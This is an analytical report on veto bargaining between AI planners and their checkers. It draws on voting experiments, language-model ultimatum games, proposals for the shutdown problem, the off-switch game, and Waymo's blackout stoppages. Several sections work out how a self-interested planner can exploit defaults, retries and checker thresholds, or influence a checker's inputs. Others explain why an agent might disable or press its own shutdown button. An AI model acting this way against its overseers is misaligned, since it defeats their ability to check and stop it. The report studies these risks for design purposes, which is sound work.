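Researchers cannot tell from field data what a voter or a president privately wanted. In a laboratory, they can set each person's preferences by paying them a different amount for each outcome.

Eavey and Miller (1983), in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, put one person, the setter, in charge of a voting committee's agenda. In the version that gave the setter the most power, the setter made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the offer failed, the committee got a fallback outcome that the experimenters had fixed beforehand. Setters could not impose the outcome that the model predicts, which is their favourite among the options that a majority prefers to the fallback. Their monopoly gave them a strong bargaining position, but members did not simply accept anything better than the fallback.

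The same two researchers also tested three-person committees in which one option gave everyone a reasonable payoff and another was the one that standard theory predicted. Eight committees out of ten chose the fair option. Fairness is the obvious explanation, but if the difference in payoff between the two options was small, the members may not have thought it worth fighting over. Experiments of this kind tend to come closer to the theory's predictions when more money is at stake.

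A proposer may control information as well as the agenda. In *Sources of Bureaucratic Influence*, Altfeld and Miller (1984) used the same kind of committee throughout and varied how much a participant knew and how much control they had over the agenda. Their first results suggest that a monopoly on either can give influence. An AI planner will often have both, because it writes the plan and knows more than the checker about what the plan will do.

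People do not always resist a self-serving agenda. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy let a committee's chair choose the order of votes on a known list of proposals. Chairs arranged the order in their own favour, and the other members did little to punish them. This seems to be because chairs were more likely than other members to return a favour, so members who supported a chair's proposal benefited later. The chair controlled only the order of votes and could not make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so the result does not contradict Eavey and Miller. But it suggests that people can find exploitation easier to accept from a proposer they deal with repeatedly.

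### Would a checker refuse an unfair offer?

The best-known evidence against the setter model comes from the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both sides with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept $1 out of $100. Many responders refuse offers well above $1, and most proposers offer much more than $1. If veto holders behave like these responders, a planner gets less than the model predicts.

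The running example, in which the planner takes x from a job worth 10, shows how much less. Suppose that the veto holder dislikes coming out behind, and that every unit by which the planner's take exceeds her own share bothers her as much as losing one unit. The planner's take exceeds her share by x − (10 − x), or 2x − 10. Accepting is therefore worth

(10 − x) − (2x − 10) = 20 − 3x

to her, and she accepts when this is at least r. The planner can take up to (20 − r)/3. This applies as long as the planner gets half or more. Below that she is not behind, and the original limit of 10 − r returns.

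| Reversion value (r) | Most the planner can take if she cares only about her own payoff | Most it can take if she also dislikes coming out behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 |

With a fallback of zero, the veto holder's dislike of unfairness secures her a third of the job's value. Because strong feelings about fairness partly protect a veto holder, she has less need of a good default. When r rises from 0 to 3, the planner loses three units in the second column but only one in the third.

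Relying on this protection in an AI system would be risky. A checker that runs a fixed program has no resentment unless its designers write something like it into the rules. If they program it to approve any migration that leaves the shop better off than a refusal would, it will always accept even the smallest improvement. The setter model describes such a checker better than it describes most people.

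A preference for fairness also helps a veto holder only if they can see what the other side is taking. Players in the ultimatum game can see how much each side would get, but Oregon's voters did not notice the state aid.

### Language models in the ultimatum game

Many checkers are language models, which learned from human writing and may have picked up human attitudes to unfair offers. Researchers have begun to examine this by having models play the ultimatum game.

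The simplest way to measure a model's acceptance threshold, the lowest value at which a veto holder says yes, is to ask the model for it. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) asks a model in the responder's role for the smallest part of $100 that it would accept. A model that aimed only to maximize its payoff would answer $0 or $1, and a much higher answer suggests some other concern. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) uses nearly the same question and varies the persona that the model adopts.

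*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* also has models make proposals, in both the ultimatum game and the dictator game, where one player divides the money and the other cannot refuse. Comparing the two games shows how much of an offer depends on the veto. A model that gives away $40 in both games is being generous, but for one that gives $40 in the ultimatum game and $5 in the dictator game, the veto accounts for most of the larger offer. A planner like the second model will behave well only while others can refuse its proposals.

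Other experiments test how easily the responder's attitude can change. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) tells each model that a proposer has received 100 tokens and offered it a share, which it must accept or reject. One group of simulated players has neutral descriptions, and a second has descriptions that stress altruism and fairness. In a third condition the researchers steer the model, which usually means altering its internal activity while it runs. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) takes a similar approach on a larger scale. It assigns social beliefs to six models, has them play 2,700 games, and compares the results with the ranges expected of people with those beliefs. The models include GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, which are now well behind the best models, so their behaviour may be a poor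 guide to that of a checker a company would install today.

If instructions can make a responder more demanding, designers have an easy way to protect a checker from bad offers. But a planner that can influence what the checker reads might use the same method to make the checker less strict.

People who rely on a checker may have views about how it should respond. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) studies such views in an experiment designed for 1,548 Americans. Participants consider 11 possible splits in one of three situations: both players are people, a language model makes the offer to a person, or a person makes the offer to a language model. If people expect a model to accept splits that a person would reject, they may be slower to object when their checker approves a plan that mostly benefits the planner.

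These experiments are about fairness. They leave the effect of the default largely untested and offer no counterpart to the Oregon evidence. In the standard instructions of *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* and *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, a refusal leaves both players with nothing. Because the fallback is fixed at zero, a researcher can learn the smallest offer a model accepts but not whether that minimum rises when a refusal would leave the model with more.

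A suitable experiment would need only a small change to the instructions, so that a refusal gave the responder $30 and still left the proposer with nothing. A responder interested only in money should raise its minimum acceptable offer from almost nothing to $30. One that disliked coming out behind as strongly as the veto holder in the table should raise it from about $33 to about $43. A responder whose minimum stayed the same would be ignoring the fallback. It would be just as easy to test the proposer by telling a model what the responder will get after a refusal and checking whether its offer changes with that amount.

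## Stopping after a rejection

The ultimatum games with language models used the simplest default, which is to stop after a rejection. In practice, stopping is worth more to some veto holders than to others, so the same default can give a planner a lot of leverage over one person and none over another.

### The same stop for two veto holders

Suppose the job in the running example is the shop's new checkout page, worth 10 to the owner, who holds the veto. If she stops the agent, she has no page, so r = 0 and the agent can take all 10.

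Suppose instead that an auditor holds the veto and the shop judges her only by how much the agent takes, so a working page is worth nothing to her. Accepting a plan that takes x is worth −x to her and stopping is worth 0, so stopping is her ideal point. She would approve a plan that took nothing, because a tie counts as approval, but if every plan takes something, she rejects them all. The result is gridlock, even though the default is the same one that let the agent take everything from the owner.

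Many veto holders fall somewhere between these two. If the finished job is worth b to the veto holder, she accepts when b − x ≥ r, so the most the planner can take is

b − r.

For the owner b is 10, and for the auditor it is 0. A software checker whose designers gave finished work a modest weight might have b = 4. With r = 0, the agent could then take 4, and the owner would keep 6. She does better by handing her veto to a checker that gives the page less weight than she does. But an honest plan may need 5 for computing time, and the checker would then block it and leave her with nothing.

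If the owner and the auditor must both approve, the lower of their two limits applies, which is the auditor's limit of zero. The same problem arises in designs for a single AI agent whose parts each hold a veto.

### A shutdown proposal with two vetoes

Designers want an agent that works on its task until someone presses a shutdown button, and then stops. An agent rewarded only for finishing its task has a reason to disable the button, because it can't finish after being shut down. Rewarding it for shutting down may give it a reason to press the button itself. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, analysed this shutdown problem in 2015. At best, they could make an agent indifferent between disabling the button and shutting itself down.

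Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, try to overcome that barrier with vetoes. They want an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to influence whether anyone presses it, and gives the same two properties to any agents it creates.

Wentworth and Lorell's toy agent acts twice, once before someone either presses the shutdown button or doesn't, and once after seeing whether it was pressed. A single action can be large, such as launching several other agents. They assume that the designers already have two utility functions, which are rules that give each outcome a score. u₁ scores progress on the task, and u₂ scores shutting down. Nobody knows how to write such functions, but MIRI's version of the problem made the same assumption.

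The agent contains a task subagent, which tries to maximize u₁, and a shutdown subagent, which tries to maximize u₂. If either objects to an action, the agent takes a fixed default action instead.

The subagents also plan from opposite assumptions about the button:

- the task subagent maximizes E[u₁ | do(button = unpressed), observations]
- the shutdown subagent maximizes E[u₂ | do(button = pressed), observations]

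E is the expected value. The do(…) notation, which comes from the study of causation, means that the subagent treats the button's state as fixed, regardless of what would normally cause it. The task subagent therefore plans as if nobody will ever press the button, and the shutdown subagent plans as if it will be pressed whatever anyone does.

With these assumptions, the two subagents can easily agree, because each gives up control only in a case it treats as impossible and so expects to lose nothing. The task subagent gives up all control if the button is pressed, and the shutdown subagent gives up all control if it isn't. Once the button's state is known, the subagent whose assumption was right controls the second action, so the agent shuts down if the button was pressed and carries on otherwise.

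Neither subagent sees any reason to tamper with the button, because neither believes its actions can affect the button. Wentworth and Lorell are less confident in this claim than in their others. Outside parties who know the real chances could offer the agent bets on the button, which might give it a motive to interfere. One commenter added that the agent would lose money on these bets.

### Why the default is a floor

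Either subagent can bring about the default by objecting, so neither will agree to a first action that it expects to be worse than the default. Whatever the agent does must therefore score at least as well as the default on both u₁ and u₂.

Suppose the task subagent wants to launch a helper program that pursues the task forever and ignores the button. The shutdown subagent expects the button to be pressed and the helper to keep running afterwards. This is presumably worse than the default under u₂, so the shutdown subagent vetoes the helper. The design keeps a later shutdown possible because this veto happens in the first step, before anyone has pressed the button. A helper whose only goal was to shut down could be launched if it did no harm to the task.

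The floor protects only what the two functions measure. Wentworth and Lorell accept that their agent would not particularly care if its actions killed the human operators as a side effect. The agent would not defend the button either, because the shutdown subagent expects a press even if somebody has removed the button, and so has no reason to veto the removal.

### Choosing the default action

Wentworth and Lorell call the choice of default action the "first and most important" of several problems that their design adds to the usual ones. The default should be tolerable to the people who built the agent. Doing nothing is the obvious candidate, but it may also be what the shutdown subagent likes best. If so, the subagent is in the auditor's position and vetoes everything, so the agent never does any work.

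To avoid this, they assume that the default is not the best outcome for either subagent. The drawback is that a default the shutdown subagent dislikes also lowers the minimum it can secure by vetoing. They also want to give the task subagent most of the bargaining power, so that people can see how the system behaves when it mostly pursues its task. In the extreme case, the task subagent would be in the position of Romer and Rosenthal's setter, and the shutdown subagent would get only what the default is worth to it. The default would then determine how much of the ability to shut down survives the first step. It is unclear how designers could give one subagent more power while both keep a full veto, since either could threaten to veto everything.

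As a repair, one commenter proposed keeping "do nothing" as the default but giving the agent an additional action, which is to do nothing and give the shutdown subagent one extra point. The default is then no longer the shutdown subagent's favourite outcome, so this subagent has something to gain from a deal.

The size of the bonus determines how much the shutdown subagent will give up. Suppose the default is worth 0 to it and it can get a one-point bonus only through a deal. It will then agree to a first action that makes shutdown up to one point worse. With a five-point bonus, it would approve more work, but also a first action that made shutdown up to five points worse. With this repair, the designers choose a number instead of a default. That may be easier, but only if they know how u₂ scores a slow or incomplete shutdown.

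### The "Invest" objection

Another commenter asked whether the vetoes would rule out any long-term investment. Suppose that, without a shutdown, the agent's two options produce these amounts in successive periods:

| Action | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Invest | −1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

After five periods, Invest is 39 ahead. People would want the agent to invest if an early shutdown is unlikely and its goals are reasonably close to theirs. But the shutdown subagent is certain that the shutdown will come in period 2, so it compares −1 with 0 and vetoes the investment.

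The reply in the comments was that the shutdown subagent has its own utility function, u₂, which need not count losses on the task. An action that loses one unit on the task could leave u₂ unchanged. This answers the example, but u₂ must still reflect anything that makes shutdown harder while leaving out the ordinary losses from doing the task. That is difficult to design because some investments involve both. A five-year contract with a supplier, for example, costs money now and is difficult to wind up later. The one-point bonus would exactly cover the loss in the table, but the shutdown subagent would still veto an investment that began with a loss of 2.

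Gridlock may get worse as more subagents hold a veto. To handle a button that someone could press at any time, Wentworth and Lorell would use one subagent for each moment at which the first press could come, plus one for the case where it never comes. They hope the same approach could eventually let people steer an agent through richer instructions. A commenter objected that this would take exponentially many subagents, so even if each one rarely used its veto, at least one would almost certainly object. If each subagent independently vetoed 1% of actions, 100 subagents would block about 63% of actions, and 1,000 would block nearly all of them.

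But the objections might not be independent. Subagents for neighbouring moments have nearly the same goal, so they would tend to object to the same actions. The commenter found this plausible for the timing of a shutdown, but still saw a problem for an agent that might have to build a power plant, bake a cake or run a pottery company and has a separate subagent for each task.

### Nash bargaining between the subagents

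Wentworth and Lorell do not specify how their subagents reach an agreement. In *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem*, A.H. (2024) tried a standard answer that the mathematician John Nash derived from a few conditions a fair compromise should meet. The parties choose the option that maximizes the product of their gains, where each party's gain is its utility from that option minus its utility if the talks failed.

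The default matters under this rule too, but less than under a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose the shop's owner and the coding agent bargain over the job's value of 10, and if they fail to agree, she gets r and the agent gets nothing. The rule gives her the amount y that maximizes (y − r)(10 − y), which is (10 + r)/2. She keeps 5 when r is 0 and 6.5 when r is 3. If the agent makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer instead, she keeps only r, which is 0 in the first case and 3 in the second.

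A.H. simplifies by multiplying the two utilities directly, which treats failed talks as worth zero to both subagents. The task subagent's utility depends only on the agent's two actions. The shutdown subagent's utility depends on the button and the second action. If the button is pressed, that utility is positive when the agent shuts down and zero when it doesn't, and if the button isn't pressed, the utility is constant.

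This guarantees that the agent shuts down when the button is pressed, provided only that shutting down leaves its task score above zero. An agent that ignored the button would multiply its task score by zero, so no amount of extra work could make up for ignoring it.

The trouble comes earlier, when the agent chooses its first action. It now behaves like a single agent that maximizes

p × B + (1 − p) × N,

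where p is the chance that someone presses the button, B is the value of the product after a press, and N is its value without one. Suppose B is 0.6, N is 0.4 and p is 10%. The expected value is 0.42. Now suppose the agent could raise p to 50% by some trick that lowers both values by 0.02. The expected value would rise to 0.48, so the agent would damage its own work in order to get itself switched off.

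If N were larger than B, the agent would instead give up resources to prevent a press. Both motives disappear only when B and N are equal. That would be a coincidence unless the designers adjusted the utilities to make them equal, and MIRI had already found problems with that approach.

A.H. did not offer this as a refutation of the original design, and Wentworth replied that it left out the main piece, the do(…) assumptions. In the original design, each subagent treats p as fixed at 0 or 1, so a trick that changes p appears to have only downsides. Two vetoes and a reasonable compromise are therefore not enough to keep the agent away from the button. Each subagent must also hold its false belief about p, and several commenters doubted that designers could maintain those beliefs in a capable agent's subagents.

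### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a better-known model in which a rejection is also worth zero. A robot aims to satisfy a person's preferences but is unsure what they are. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action to her and wait. If it waits, she can let it act or switch it off. The table shows what each combination of choices is worth to her, where U is the value of the action.

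| Robot's choice | She would switch it off | She would let it act |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 0 | U |
| Act without asking | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

She knows U and, if she is rational, allows the action only when U is at least 0. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting without asking is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Asking is worth 6, because she will stop the action whenever it would be harmful. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a robot never loses by asking a rational person, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be good or bad for her.

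The result depends on her judgement. If she chose wrongly 40% of the time in this example, asking her would be no better than acting alone. The paper gives the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

The robot in this game isn't trying to take anything from her, so setting the value of being switched off to zero does no harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do this "without loss of generality", because U can measure how much better the action is than being switched off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) uses the same zero. But if a selfish planner took the robot's place, her rule of allowing anything with U ≥ 0 would allow any plan that is no worse for her than stopping. The planner would look for the plan that leaves her exactly at zero. If stopping were very bad for her, that plan could be very bad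 for her too and still pass.

### When stopping is worse than never starting

Stopping leaves things as they were only if nothing has happened yet. Suppose a refusal would leave the owner with a half-finished migration that costs 2 to repair. Then r is −2, and the agent can take 12 if it can reach something beyond the value of the job. She would then end up with −2, which is worse than if she had never started the job but no worse than stopping now.

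An auditor who cares only about what the agent takes ignores the broken database and still rejects every plan, so the shop loses 2. If the shop also starts to blame her for that damage, she loses 2 by rejecting a plan, so she will accept any plan that lets the agent take up to 2.

| Veto holder | Most the planner can take if stopping costs nothing | Most it can take if stopping costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
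| Owner who wants the page | 10 | 12 |
| Auditor judged only by what the agent takes | 0 | 0 |
| Auditor judged by that and by the damage from stopping | 0 | 2 |

A planner might arrange for stopping to be this harmful, but it often won't need to, because a lot of ordinary work has a stage when interrupting it does damage.

Engineers deal with this by giving a system a safe state, in which it can stop without causing harm. Some databases can run a whole migration as a transaction, so an interruption undoes every change. For the shop, this would raise r from −2 to 0 and cut the most the agent can take from 12 to 10. That maximum would not fall further, because the owner would still have no checkout page after a refusal.

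European law will require something similar. Under *Article 14* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, the people who oversee a high-risk system must, as appropriate, be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". The article does not define a safe state.

This requirement does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. In October 2026, European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an updated timeline, listed one published standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development. For industrial robots and other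 machines, the Commission must instead write the high-risk requirements into the EU's machinery rules (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

### Robotaxis in a blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car would sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm its choice before going on. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion.

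In this report's terms, the car was the planner, the remote worker held the veto, and the default was for the car to stay put until the worker answered. On an ordinary day this default causes little disruption, because one car waits briefly and the others drive around it.

Stopping caused problems during the December blackout in San Francisco. The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that company data show 1,593 stoppages there. Each lasted at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants. If all had been on duty and each check had taken a minute, the last of 800 simultaneous requests would have waited more than 11 minutes.

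SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, lists at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car by hand. Stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. A city employee who called Waymo's hotline for emergency services spent 53 minutes on hold. The full extent of the disruption is unknown, partly because Waymo declined to tell the city how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

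The value of stopping therefore depended on how many other cars had stopped. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, so clearing one could mean moving another first. A designer who worked out r by studying a single stopped car would have missed this. A company that runs thousands of coding agents could face the same problem if a fault led its checker to reject all their work at once.

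Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. A parked car is much safer than one stopped in a junction. But a car has to drive to a parking space, so it cannot park if a rejection makes it stop where it is.

The bad default weakened the veto even though the cars were not trying to gain anything from their supervisors. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", which means they will probably request approval less often. The cars' record at 7,000 signals suggests that this may well be the right decision.

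## Letting the planner propose again

Codex and Claude Code let an agent try again after a denial, up to a limit. Many simpler systems ask the same model for another answer, which engineers call resampling.

How much a retry helps the veto holder depends on where the next proposal comes from. If it comes from a process that ignores what she will accept, refusing becomes valuable and the planner's leverage shrinks. If the same self-interested planner writes it, even unlimited retries may leave her no better off than stopping.

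### Fresh draws

Suppose the owner of the online shop can veto a migration, and each time she does, a process that doesn't take her limits into account proposes another. Each migration is worth between 0 and 10 to her, with every value equally likely. Each retry lowers her payoff by 0.5 because of computing time and delay, and she can retry as often as she likes.

Economists have studied this problem in people looking for a job or a low price. In *Search*, McMillan and Rothschild (1994) show that the best rule is to accept any offer at or above a fixed value and refuse the rest. That value is what the searcher can expect from starting again, which for the owner is the reversion value, r.

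To find r, suppose she holds a plan worth exactly r. One more draw should then gain her, on average, exactly what it costs. The chance that a draw beats her plan is (10 − r)/10, and a draw that does so is better by (10 − r)/2 on average. Multiplying the two and setting the result equal to the cost gives

(10 − r)²/20 = 0.5,

so r is about 6.8. She refuses roughly two draws out of three. On average she pays 1.6 for 3.2 draws and ends up with a plan worth 8.4, which leaves her with 6.8.

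Now suppose a self-interested agent writes the first migration, and fresh draws follow if she refuses it. The agent can take at most 3.2, but could take all 10 if a refusal stopped the job. The table shows how this limit changes with the loss from each retry.

| Cost of each retry | Reversion value (r) | Most the first planner can take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
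| 2 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 |

Variety among the draws matters as well as cost, because the owner can keep the good draws and refuse the bad ones. If every draw were worth between 4 and 6, the average would still be 5, but r would fall to 4.6. If half the draws were worth 10 and the other half nothing, r would rise to 9. The owner therefore has little reason to ask again if the model writes nearly the same migration each time.

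A limit on retries lowers r too. Under a rule like Codex's, where three denials in a row end the agent's turn, the owner would accept any third draw, since refusing it leaves her with nothing. Refusing the second draw is worth 4.5 to her (an average draw minus the cost), and refusing the first is worth 5.5, so the lowest value she would accept falls with each draw.

### When one planner makes every offer

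The calculation changes if a self-interested planner writes all the proposals. Suppose the owner expects the next plan to leave her with 6.8. Waiting for it costs 0.5, so she will accept 6.3 now, and the planner offers exactly that. But the same planner will write the next plan and reason the same way, so she can't expect 6.8 from that one either. If she expects 6.3, she will accept 5.8 now. The argument repeats until the plan leaves her with nothing, because she would rather cancel the job than accept any less. So r is back to 0, the value of stopping, and the planner can take all 10.

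Diamond (1971), in *A Model of Price Adjustment*, found the same problem in shopping. McMillan and Rothschild illustrate it with stores that pay $1 for an item that every customer values at $2. A customer learns a store's price only by going there, and each visit has a cost. No price below $2 can last, however many stores compete and however small the cost of a visit. If the cheapest store charges less than $2, it can raise its price by slightly less than the cost of a visit without losing anyone, because a customer who walked out would spend more on the next visit than she could save.

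Rival planners would not help the owner either, then, if she saw one plan at a time and paid for each new one.

Diamond's own model follows prices over time. Each customer has a limit on what they will pay, and those who leave a store without buying raise their limit before trying the next. Stores profit by charging at least the lowest customer's limit, so prices and limits rise together until they reach the price a monopolist would choose. Diamond warned that this exact result depends heavily on the assumptions. If a store that overcharges loses future customers, the price settles lower, though probably still above the competitive level. Diamond also suspected that tourists, who arrive with a fixed idea of the right price, might lower prices for residents. A checker with a fixed acceptance threshold resembles these tourists, because bad offers don't lower its threshold.

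Resampling a language model may not give the owner the kind of fresh draws she needs. Two runs may produce quite different files, but if in every run the model asks for as much as it thinks she will accept, the differences don't benefit her.

Some systems may mix honest draws with draws from a planner that always leaves her with exactly r. Suppose a share h of the draws are honest, with values spread evenly from 0 to 10. Only these can improve her position, so she loses 0.5/h on average for each chance of improvement. When h is one half, that loss is 1 and r is 5.5. When h is one tenth, the loss is 5 and r is 0, so retrying is no better than stopping, even though honest plans still turn up.

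The same holds in politics when everyone knows the veto holder's wishes. *Rethinking Political Bargaining* (Primo, 2002) found that neither the number of rounds nor the players' impatience changes the one-offer outcome.

The owner can guarantee herself 0 only because she can cancel. If the system kept asking until she approved something, she would lose another 0.5 with each refusal, without limit, and the planner could demand more than the job was worth.

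### When the planner doesn't know her limit

A planner that is unsure what the veto holder will accept can learn from a refusal. The veto holder may therefore refuse a plan she would otherwise accept, to seem harder to please.

Suppose the owner has an old checkout page that is worth either 1 or 6 to her, and the planner thinks both values are equally likely. An owner with the poor page would let the planner take up to 9, and one with the good page up to 4. If the planner can make only one offer, it will ask for 9, because that succeeds half the time and brings in 4.5 on average, while asking for 4 would bring in 4 for certain.

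If the planner can propose again, it will want to ask for 4 after a refusal, since it now thinks the old page is probably good. An owner with the poor page can foresee this, and if she loses little by waiting, she refuses 9 as well. The planner then ends up asking for about 4 from the start. The economist Ronald Coase made this argument in 1972 about a monopolist selling a durable good, who in effect competes with its own future offers because customers can wait for the price to fall.

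The owner benefits from this only if she keeps the old page running while the agent revises its plan. Ali and colleagues describe a result by the economists Board and Pycia for buyers who must end the negotiation to get their alternative. Suppose the owner has to cancel the agent before she can use the old page. If the page is good, she gains nothing by waiting for an offer that leaves her with 6, so she cancels at once. The planner can then infer that any owner who keeps negotiating has the poor page, and it can keep asking for 9.

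So retries are worth more to a veto holder whose fallback is already in place than to one who must give up on the planner to get it. A shop therefore has a reason to leave the old page live during the negotiation.

### Starting with a low offer

The owner in these examples always wants the planner to take less. A council voting on a library's budget instead has an ideal increase and dislikes both larger and smaller ones. Ali and colleagues show that such preferences give the proposer another strategy, which they call leapfrogging.

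Suppose the library wants a budget rise of 10%, and a refusal by the council freezes the budget for now. The library doesn't know whether the council's ideal rise is 4% or 6%. A council that wants 4% will accept up to 8%, by the formula 2V − q. A council that wants 6% would accept 10% if the only alternative were the freeze, but it prefers 8%.

If the library asks for 10% first and drops to 8% after a refusal, a patient council that wants 6% will refuse the 10% and wait for the 8%. By Coase's argument, the library gets about 8% even if it asks for 10% first.

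With leapfrogging, the library starts by proposing about 2%. A council that wants 4% accepts, because it expects the next proposal to be 10%, which it likes less than a freeze. A council that wants 6% is willing to refuse, because 2% and 10% are equally far from its ideal. The library makes the first offer slightly lower than 2% to allow for the cost of delay. After a refusal, the library is sure that the council wants 6%. It then proposes 10% and has no reason to offer less, because this council prefers 10% to a freeze.

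| Library's strategy | Result if the council wants 4% | Result if the council wants 6% | Library's average if 6% has an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start high, then concede | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Leapfrog | 2% | 10% | 8.4% |

The library gains only if it is fairly confident that the council wants 6%. If the chance of that is below three quarters, the library does better by conceding. Leapfrogging leaves a council that wants 4% better off than before, because 2% is closer to its ideal than 8% is. The more sympathetic council ends up with a bigger rise than it wanted.

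Ali and colleagues extend the argument to a continuous range of possible ideal points, with losses that grow with the square of the distance from the ideal point. They compare the proposer's results with its commitment payoff, the most it could get by binding itself in advance to a whole plan of offers. If both sides are patient and the proposer's beliefs meet certain conditions, there is an equilibrium in which the proposer gets almost all of this payoff even though it cannot bind itself. In an equilibrium, neither side gains by departing from what the other expects.

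In one such equilibrium, the proposer begins by offering the status quo. A veto holder with a low ideal accepts, which ends the bargaining. If the offer is refused, the proposer makes a series of falling offers that stop at a floor. The floor is believable because the veto holders for whom the proposer would have gone lower have already accepted the status quo.

The same situation can have another equilibrium in which the proposer starts with a high proposal and soon gives in. The veto holder then gets roughly her favourite outcome unless it is extreme. For some beliefs about her ideal, the proposer loses nothing, because its best plan was to let her choose freely. For others, it does much worse than under leapfrogging and may do worse than with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

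The mathematics does not determine which pattern will occur. Ali and colleagues attribute this to norms and suggest studying it in laboratory experiments. So it is hard to predict how a language model would behave as a proposer, though one trained on human negotiation may well have learned to open high and then concede.

In the running example, leapfrogging would not work on the shop's owner, because an owner of any type would accept a plan that took very little. It could work where the veto holder has a preferred size for a change, such as rewriting four tables. A small first migration would then be weak evidence that the agent has modest aims.

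### Repeated referendums

Romer and Rosenthal considered sequences of elections in their 1979 paper. As Ladha and colleagues summarise the model, the school board knows what each resident wants but not who will vote. Residents ignore the possibility of another vote, and the fallback stays the same throughout. The board does best by starting with a high proposal, in case turnout is favourable, and lowering it after each defeat. It may even expect to lose the first vote.

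Suppose, for example, that a proposed rise of x% passes with probability 1 − x/10, and a final defeat means no rise. If the board gets one vote, it should ask for 5%, which gives it an average rise of 2.5%. If it can hold up to three votes, it should ask for about 7% first, then 6.3%, then 5%, and its average rise nearly doubles to 4.8%. The board gains because it has up to three chances at a favorable turnout, even though voters are no more generous than before.

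Oregon's boards could hold up to eight votes in some years, but their small cuts after a defeat suggest that they didn't plan in this way. Ladha and colleagues also found no clear evidence that boards adjusted their proposals to the size of a defeat, but they had so few repeated votes to study that they could have missed a modest effect.

Voters who expect a second proposal may vote differently on the first. *Sequential referenda with sophisticated voters* (Rosenthal and Zame, 2022) studies a setter that can make two proposals to such voters. The setter never does worse than with one proposal, and whether it does better depends on the spread of voters' preferences. In some cases the voters' foresight removes the whole benefit of a second proposal, and in others the setter exploits that foresight and does better than it would against naive voters. Voters can also gain from the second proposal,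 because their interests and the setter's are not directly opposed.

### When revisions help the proposer

A setter that can make unlimited proposals can end up worse off than one that can't revise its offer. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (Evdokimov, 2024) works out when this happens. It assumes a setter that always wants more, and looks mainly at cases where the setter's offers fall over time.

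Suppose the council's ideal rise is either 2% or 5%. If the alternative is a freeze, it would accept up to 4% in the first case and up to 10% in the second. A library with a single offer can ask for a safe 4% or gamble on 10%. If it can revise its offer, it will fall back to 4% after enough refusals. A council that wants 5% likes 4% and 6% equally, so it won't accept much more than 6% when it can get 4% by waiting. The library therefore gets about 6% from this council and 4% from one that wants 2%.

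| Chance that the council wants 5% | Library's average with one offer | Library's average with revisions |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 80% | 8% | 5.6% |

Being able to revise its offer helps an uncertain library because it no longer has to choose between a safe offer and a gamble. It hurts a confident library, which would rather make one large demand that it can't back down from. If the council's possible ideals are close together, say 2% and 3%, a library that can revise gets no more than 4%, whichever ideal the council has.

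A committee can be easier to exploit than one person. Evdokimov considers voters who each have private evidence about how much spending is needed, and a setter (here, the library) that sees how each of them votes. Suppose a large rise needs at least two votes, and the evidence points to a high need. Two members might both prefer to vote no so that the library concludes the need is low and asks for less. But if only one votes no, the conflicting votes cancel out, and the library learns nothing and proposes the same rise again. A lone no vote therefore only delays the rise. If the voters' evidence is equally reliable and very accurate, the library can get as much as if it had known the need all along.

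This can fail when one member has much better evidence than the others, because the library will then believe that member's no vote. The committee that Ali and colleagues describe is also harder to exploit. Its proposer sees only whether a proposal passed, and its members, who know one another's preferences, behave like a single veto holder whose preferences are in the middle of the group's. The two models differ in other ways, but they suggest that developers who use several checkers should be careful about showing the agent how each one voted.

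### Retries and checker error

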